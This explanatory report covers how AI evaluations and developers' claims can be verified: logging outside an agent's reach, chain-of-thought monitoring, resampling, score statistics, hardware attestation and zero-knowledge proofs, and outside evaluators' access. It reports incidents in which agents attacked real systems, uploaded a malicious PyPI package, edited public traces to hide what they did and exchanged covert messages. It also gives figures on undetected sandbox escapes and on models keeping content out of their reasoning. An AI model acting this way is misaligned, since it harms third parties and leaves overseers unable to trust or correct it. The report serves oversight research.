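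All four incidents also involved an inaccurate record. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A log that copied the intended settings would have contained the line "network: off", and anyone using it to choose which transcripts to search would have skipped the ones that mattered most. Evaluators should therefore record the network access they measured as well as the access they meant to allow. A simple test is to try to reach an outside website from the agent's machine before the run begins.

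### An alert at AISI

AISI discovered its incident through a network log. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the full set of 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

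The behaviour had started on 25 July and went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, which it did because of restrictions on GitHub, where it was trying to insert malicious code into a public project. AISI had deliberately allowed ordinary internet access, so an agent that kept to ordinary connections might not have triggered the alert.

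The incident is also a reason not to rely on public traces alone. When someone publicly challenged the agent's proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edits could have misled anyone who visited the page afterwards. AISI has since been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

The software that writes the log should run on a machine the agent cannot change, with passwords and keys the agent never has. This separation is the most important protection against an agent that tampers with its own record. A hash chain can't replace it, because an agent that controls the recorder can write false entries from the start. The software should also send each entry to storage as soon as it is created, so that a crash or reset doesn't erase recent steps.

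Evaluators should compare the transcripts with logs from independent systems. A network gateway can record every outgoing connection, and the operating system can record which programs ran and which files changed. Suppose the network log for a run shows 40 connections, but the transcript accounts for only 38. Someone has to explain the other two. The recorder may have missed a step, or a script may have made the connections. When the network is supposed to be off, even one successful connection shows that the setting is wrong.

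Because most internet traffic is encrypted, network logs often show where data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained. They would not show that an agent had deleted line 92. They can also make misuse look routine. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal software package service that they had permission to use. A list of the services they contacted would have given little cause for concern, although the volume of traffic was very unusual.

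Someone also has to act on the comparison. OpenAI's responders found the agents' messages in June but let the evaluation continue. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. For evaluators with less money, a sensible minimum is to keep the network gateway's log and check it after each batch of runs.

None of this protects readers from a dishonest evaluator who controls every log. They need copies or hashes that somebody else holds, or records from a party with different interests, as Hugging Face had in July.

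### What written reasoning can show

Even a complete and unaltered chain of thought may be a poor guide to why a model acted. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had often written this in its reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew the claim and acknowledged it should not have relied only on Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

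In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic took the results of the model's actions from the transcript and showed them one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that a result came from a real system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence but that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

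This reasoning can mislead other models too. Anthropic tested a new monitor, a model that reads chains of thought after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real.

Researchers had warned that chains of thought might not remain reliable evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommended that developers monitor them, but called the method imperfect and warned that later design decisions could weaken it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December 2026, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to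 monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. A short chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did little planning, though the test doesn't show that models hide their reasoning in practice.

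Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI earlier built more than 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Leading models did poorly, which was reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily keep things out of it. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. All of these tests used explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out unprompted in ordinary use.

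The trend may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and 14 co-authors, mostly at OpenAI, studied what changes these two abilities. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. That is a problem for OpenAI, whose response to the Hugging Face incident included more chain-of-thought monitoring.

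A record of a model's actions can't fully replace a record of its reasoning. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

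### Testing a model's explanation

Evaluators can test a model's stated reason for an action by resampling, which means rerunning the model from an edited point in the transcript. They cut the transcript off just before the action, change one piece of evidence, then let the model continue many times and count how often it takes the same action. In the invoice example, they could stop before the agent deletes line 92 and add a note that the check is still needed. If the agent deletes the line as often with the note as without it, its belief that the check was obsolete probably wasn't the main cause.

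Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet connection was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet. In the reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Belief in a simulation seems to have had some influence, since certainty that the target was real stopped the attack. But strong evidence short of certainty did not stop it, which would be surprising if the model had given much weight to whether the target was real.

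Another experiment suggested that the model kept going partly because of its own earlier actions. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing in the text, 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns back, and never without a reminder.

Resampling can also show whether the outcome of a single run was typical. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model realised that it was on the real internet and ended its attack. Someone who read only that transcript would think well of the model, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

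The results need careful interpretation because an edited transcript may seem unnatural to the model, and a rerun that starts halfway through keeps whatever the model had already done. Anthropic also used model judges to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient usually affects both conditions similarly.

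A simpler method is to pause the transcript and ask the model a question, such as whether its actions could affect real people. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note that operators would not read. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite the possible harm, it withdrew its admission in 56% of cases. Comparing such answers can reveal inconsistency, but not which answer was sincere.

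Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. One tool turns them into a written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the patterns that usually come before a particular word. The descriptions can include invented details and the second tool only scores single words, so Anthropic gives weight to a result mainly when both tools agree. For Mythos 5, the tools gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

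Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a reasonable view of how mature the methods are. But both depend on the model describing itself honestly and accurately, which was in doubt here. Resampling therefore seems the better test when a stated reason would excuse the model.

These methods also require access to the model. In the Hugging Face incident, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. METR had the agents' raw reasoning but could not query that model to test it. Evaluators who want to be able to run such tests later need to preserve the exact version of the model along with the log.

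## Can an outsider confirm a reported score?

Suppose a developer reports that its agent repaired 75% of 500 faults like the one in the invoice program. An outsider can try to confirm this by examining the logs, rerunning the test, or obtaining technical proof that the named model produced the results on the named test. If the logs are genuine, they show how the developer arrived at 75%. A rerun doesn't depend on the developer's records, but it will rarely give exactly 75%, so the outsider has to decide how large a difference matters. Technical proof could establish which model ran even if neither side trusts the other, but it is still at the prototype stage for evaluations.

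### Sharing logs that are too sensitive to publish

With the full logs, an outsider can recount the successes, regrade the submissions and look for cheating without paying to run the agent. Developers unwilling to publish the full logs can still share them in a limited form.

Redaction means removing the sensitive passages. In the invoice logs, the developer could replace each customer's name with a consistent label such as "customer 3", so readers can still see whether the agent billed the right person. But redaction can remove evidence readers need. If the developer blanks out every tool result, readers can't tell whether the agent downloaded the published fix.

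With gated access, the developer shows the full logs only to approved readers, who agree to keep them confidential. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers likewise share worked solutions only on request, which makes the solutions less likely to end up in training data or be accessible to an agent during a test.

A developer can combine the two methods by publishing redacted logs with hashes of the originals and letting a few independent reviewers read the originals. The reviewers can then confirm that the originals match the hashes and that the redactions hide nothing important.

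### Why a rerun gives a different score

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 58.9%, compared with the developer's figure of 66.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to prompting, because the developer's figure came from a test that gave the model five worked examples with each question, while theirs gave none. A compressed version of the model, with a different limit on input length, scored 51.4%, then 52.6% and 48.6% in two more runs. The researchers attribute this four-point spread to random sampling.

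OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

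Agents are especially sensitive to choices in the test setup, including the token budget. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often cope well with real technical faults, such as a connection that times out, but fail when someone rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning. Even evaluators with identical transcripts can report different results if they treat cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

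How closely a rerun should copy the original depends on its purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always grading outputs in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt the prompts to each model when they want to know the most it can do. An outsider who wants to confirm a developer's score should first copy the developer's settings as closely as possible. If the scores match, changing one setting at a time will show how much the result depends on each one. CAISI would like benchmark developers to document the tools, internet access and rules that should apply to every agent.

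### Is a four-point lead real?

Even with identical settings, chance affects every score. Suppose system A scores 75% and system B scores 71%, each on its own random sample of 500 tasks. The standard error of a score measures how far it typically strays from the system's true success rate. For a score p on n tasks, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives 1.94 percentage points for A and 2.03 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(1.94² + 2.03²), or 2.8 points, so A's four-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. That is too often to rank A above B with any confidence. With the same two scores, evaluators would need about 1,000 tasks per system for the lead to reach two standard errors, a common minimum.

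Giving both systems the same 500 tasks can help a lot, because neither can then benefit from drawing an easier sample. Tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one of them solves. If A alone solves a tasks and B alone solves b, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
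| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80 | 2.7 points | 1.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.5 points | 2.6 |

System A leads by 20 tasks in every row, but the evidence is much stronger when the systems agree on most tasks. A reader can't do this calculation from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish the result of every task. The calculation accounts only for chance, not for faulty tasks or for one system having seen the answers.

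### Why repeated attempts matter

One run can't show how much an agent's score would vary if someone repeated the test. Suppose two agents both score 75% on 500 tasks. One always solves the same 375 tasks and fails the other 125, so every rerun gives 75%. The other has a 75% chance of solving each task, so its score varies between reruns with a standard error of 1.9 points.

If an outsider reran the second agent and got 72%, the three-point gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, which could happen without either evaluator making a mistake. If both had averaged five attempts at every task, the same gap would be 2.4 standard errors and worth investigating. But repeated attempts don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Running an agent once on each of 500 tasks usually gives a better estimate of how it will do on new tasks than running it five times on each of 100.

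A comment from Princeton University drew on a study of 14 models that ran each task five times, and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The comment argues that the pattern of failures matters to users, because a company can avoid giving an agent a kind of task it always fails, but can't do this when the failures are unpredictable.

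### Is it the same model?

A rerun is informative only if the outsider tests the same model the developer tested. A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, and a reseller can substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the main possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or an entirely different model.

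*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect from the returned text alone whether a provider has substituted a different model. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model and uses it to measure how improbable each of the provider's replies is. A reply from a different model usually contains some words that the claimed model would have been unlikely to produce. Honest providers differ in settings such as temperature, which can make all their replies somewhat more or less probable. The method therefore adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the replies that remain very improbable.

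TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models. An audit of 200 replies had at most a 6.9% chance of wrongly flagging an honest service. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the replies with another model's, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and used a few minutes of GPU time.

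The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, it never detected the substitute when 10% of the replies came from it, and did so in only 7% of audits when a quarter did. This is a serious weakness for confirming scores, since an outsider might test an older or newer version by mistake. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Other methods don't need the weights, but *CertClaim* (2026) warns that many compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, and can mistake an honest provider's new system prompt or settings for a substitution.

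### Private and blind tests

A model could also get a high score because it trained on the questions. Evaluators can prevent this with a blind test, which keeps the questions private from the developer until the evaluation. Running a private test on a hosted model is risky, however, because the company hosting it receives every question.

In 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program of blind tests. Organisations contribute a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the data in an environment closed to outsiders. In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) said it would publish each model's name and scores, with a measure of the scores' uncertainty.

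AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and warn that a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the later phases. AITE is a useful template for blind testing, but it can't yet confirm the scores that developers of large language models usually advertise.

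Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that half of τ-Bench's airline tasks were faulty because they could read the tasks. If the tasks had been secret, only the benchmark's owners could have found the faults, and readers would have had to trust them to look. Owners can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the questions, letting independent reviewers inspect the rest, and releasing old questions once they replace them. They can also publish a hash of the full set in advance, to show that they didn't change it after seeing the results.

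### Hardware that signs what it ran

None of these methods proves which weights produced a particular answer. An ordinary log can't prove it either, as the consultancy noze points out in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

One solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory. Its design prevents even the computer's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The chip contains a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the environment has loaded.

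Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to run benchmarks like this. The evaluator and the developer first check an attestation that the environment is genuine and has loaded software they both accept. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. Only the environment can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The environment hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and signs a record linking both hashes to the score. Anyone can look up this record in a public log. Customers can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that was tested.

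Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's secure environment, which required ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the protection roughly doubled it again. The researchers expected a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. At the time, such GPUs couldn't be combined securely, which limited the size of the model.

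Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware. According to noze, NVIDIA does not count sophisticated physical attacks among the threats its secure H100 chips protect against. This matters in an evaluation because the developer may own the machine and so have physical access to it.

Companies already use this hardware, but mainly to protect customers' prompts. Google has described such a system for its Private AI Compute service. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names several smaller providers that advertise the protection and reports that OpenAI was testing it in November 2026. An auditor can compare a provider's attestations with fingerprints of its published code. Signing benchmark scores would use the same hardware, but Schnabl's system for doing so is a research prototype.

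### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that reveals nothing useful about them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that reply from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

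*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main techniques. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets someone verify such a sum without adding it up.

Here is a tiny example. The provider claims that the formula 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. (The four terms are 1, 1, 3 and 6.)

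1. The provider adds up the terms for both values of y and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The checker sets x to 0 and then to 1, and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, for which 2 + 7x is 37. The provider now sends 11 + 15y, which is the original formula with x = 5. The checker sets y to 0 and then to 1, and gets 11 + 26 = 37.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 4, for which 11 + 15y is 71. The original formula with x = 5 and y = 4 also gives 71, so the checker accepts the claim.

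A provider that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong expression in step 1, such as 2 + 8x. This gives 42 at x = 5 instead of the correct 37, so the provider would have to keep sending wrong expressions until the checker caught it in the last comparison. It would escape only if the checker happened to pick a value where a wrong expression and the right one agree. In real systems, the checker picks from so many values that this almost never happens. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

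In a real proof, the last comparison depends on the secret weights. The provider supplies the one value this comparison needs and proves it is consistent with the commitment, while random numbers mask everything else. For operations that aren't simple sums, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but making one is expensive because the provider has to account for every intermediate number. Recent systems are much faster than earlier ones:

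| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 1.5 | Server processor |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | up to 1.4 | Server processor |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 GPU |

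These figures are only a rough guide because the systems differ in hardware, numerical precision and level of security, and some prove the reading of a prompt while others prove the generation of a reply. According to noze, by mid-August the start-up Attestable had not named its proof method or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its benchmarks.

FlashProve handles by far the largest of these models, Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve on 2 November, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens per second. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only the part used, so the task is much easier than the model's full size suggests.

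FlashProve is open source, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, calls it a prototype and puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the commitment takes about 39 minutes on one H100. Each reply comes with a proof of about 19 megabytes, which a home computer can check in 17 seconds. This is convenient for one reply, but an agent that took 50 steps on each of 500 tasks would produce 25,000 replies, with 475 gigabytes of proofs and about 118 hours of checking.

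Faster methods check less of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then discloses a small sample of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds. But the sample reveals some of the model's weights, and a small error outside it could go undetected.

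### What a valid proof leaves open

Proving that a model wrote a reply doesn't prove the score. For the invoice task, someone would also have to prove that the harness ran the commands, that the test program gave the stated result, and that the evaluators didn't discard any runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer for a simpler kind of test, with a method for proving how well a committed model does on text that an auditor chooses, measured by the model's training objective. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, the proof took 131 seconds. Secure hardware is more practical for agents, because it can run the model and the grader together and sign the result.

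A commitment also fixes the weights without showing that they are any good. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised size but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof is still valid. The model customers use may differ from the one in the proof, since the systems they measured first convert a model's numbers to a simpler format.

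A developer that knows the test questions can cheat even if every calculation is correct. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) designed training data so that a model trained on it in the normal way would pass a particular test. The model scored more than 99% on the test data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A cryptographic proof of the higher score would have been valid. The researchers found that six of nine recently published methods for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

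Their remedy is to use test data independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the developer should commit to the model before the auditor draws the questions. The auditor also needs new questions for each evaluation if the developer learns much about the old ones during the test.

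## How much can outside evaluators see, and how independent are they?

Even a score that everyone accepts as genuine covers only the tasks in the test. Developers also make claims about how they train their models, how well they monitor them and what the models have done inside the company. Outsiders can check those claims only with information the developer holds, and so far the developer has usually decided who sees it and on what terms.

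### What each level of access allows

Suppose the company that makes the invoice agent also uses it on its own software, and claims it would notice if the agent deleted a safety check from that software. To check this, an outsider needs to see the company's monitoring records and try to get a deletion past the monitor. Giving the agent more invoice faults wouldn't test the claim, which is about the company's monitoring.

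| Level of access | A claim the evaluator can test |
| --- | --- |
| Public interface | The product that customers use repairs 75% of the faults |
| Early access to the finished model | The model is safe enough to release, as far as short tests can show |
| Raw reasoning and a version without safeguards | The model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, not because it refused or held back |
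| Internal documents and staff | The developer's risk report represents its own evidence fairly |
| Embedded work | The company's monitors would catch an agent that deleted the check |

Evaluators who rely on public access can publish without anyone's approval. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the developers' involvement. But such reviews can only happen after a model is released, and a hosted model's safety filters may hide what the model can do.

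Early access gives the developer time to act on the results. OpenAI has offered it to outside evaluators since GPT-4. But the tests can be brief. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few evaluations. It based its assessment mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

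For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model. METR still couldn't tell whether OpenAI's models might be learning to evade the company's monitoring. It thinks evaluators can't establish this with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Internal documents let an evaluator compare what a developer publishes with what the developer knows. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限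 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

Access to private material can change an evaluator's conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of its public August 2026 risk report, METR thought that two ways for models to sabotage safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. But a reviewer who works from documents still depends on the developer to record what matters and answer questions honestly.

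An embedded evaluator can look for evidence that nobody thought to put in a document and come back when something is missing. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company.

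| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Depends heavily on what the company supplies | Best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Depends less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
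| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and internal processes | Takes few of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with continuous checks | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit finding can go out of date within days or weeks, for example when the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

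Placing AAL-1 at the peak of current practice implies that no developer had yet undergone a company-wide audit that relied little on its word. Some of the embedded work that began in autumn 2026 seems closer to AAL-2, since it covers internal systems and company-wide practices. It is well short of AAL-4, because an evaluator who searches a developer's records with the developer's own tools cannot rule out that the developer has hidden some records.

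Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit if companies adopted the scale. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. It is a weaker reason to doubt their account of current practice, because there they are describing the limits of their own organisations' work.

### The terms of METR's reviews

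METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the review as formal oversight.

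For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood took no fee but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were free to describe the terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except what the report points out.

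In the same report, METR says it depends on good relationships with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. No payment was involved, but an evaluator that can work only by invitation still has a reason to keep developers' goodwill.

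METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can criticise a developer under such terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review because it expected the report to change.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

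These cases are good evidence that the veto didn't silence METR, but they can't show how a veto affects evaluators in general, because readers never see a review that a developer has blocked.

Two METR publications from 5 November show how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

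METR could disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot weigh the missing evidence for themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what it meant, so a second evaluator might well have reached a different conclusion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and what they agreed to

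In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models, according to the text quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

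Anthropic reported on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR employees had received company computers, desks, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

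| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards | Four claims about whether models would subvert OpenAI and whether it would notice |
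| Redactions | Predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls within them | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms with METR come close to its promise. Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, and it can't veto publication. The main exceptions are that Anthropic will share model architecture only with special approval and has the final say over what counts as redactable. The new terms also may not cover all of METR's work there. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the predefined categories it had announced three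 weeks earlier.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. It offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first assessment would cover one training run, OpenAI's largest so far that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and METR could set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, and the announcement's wording supports this. The arrangement may still satisfy the White House Accord, a pledge on outside evaluation that both companies signed. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could widen them.

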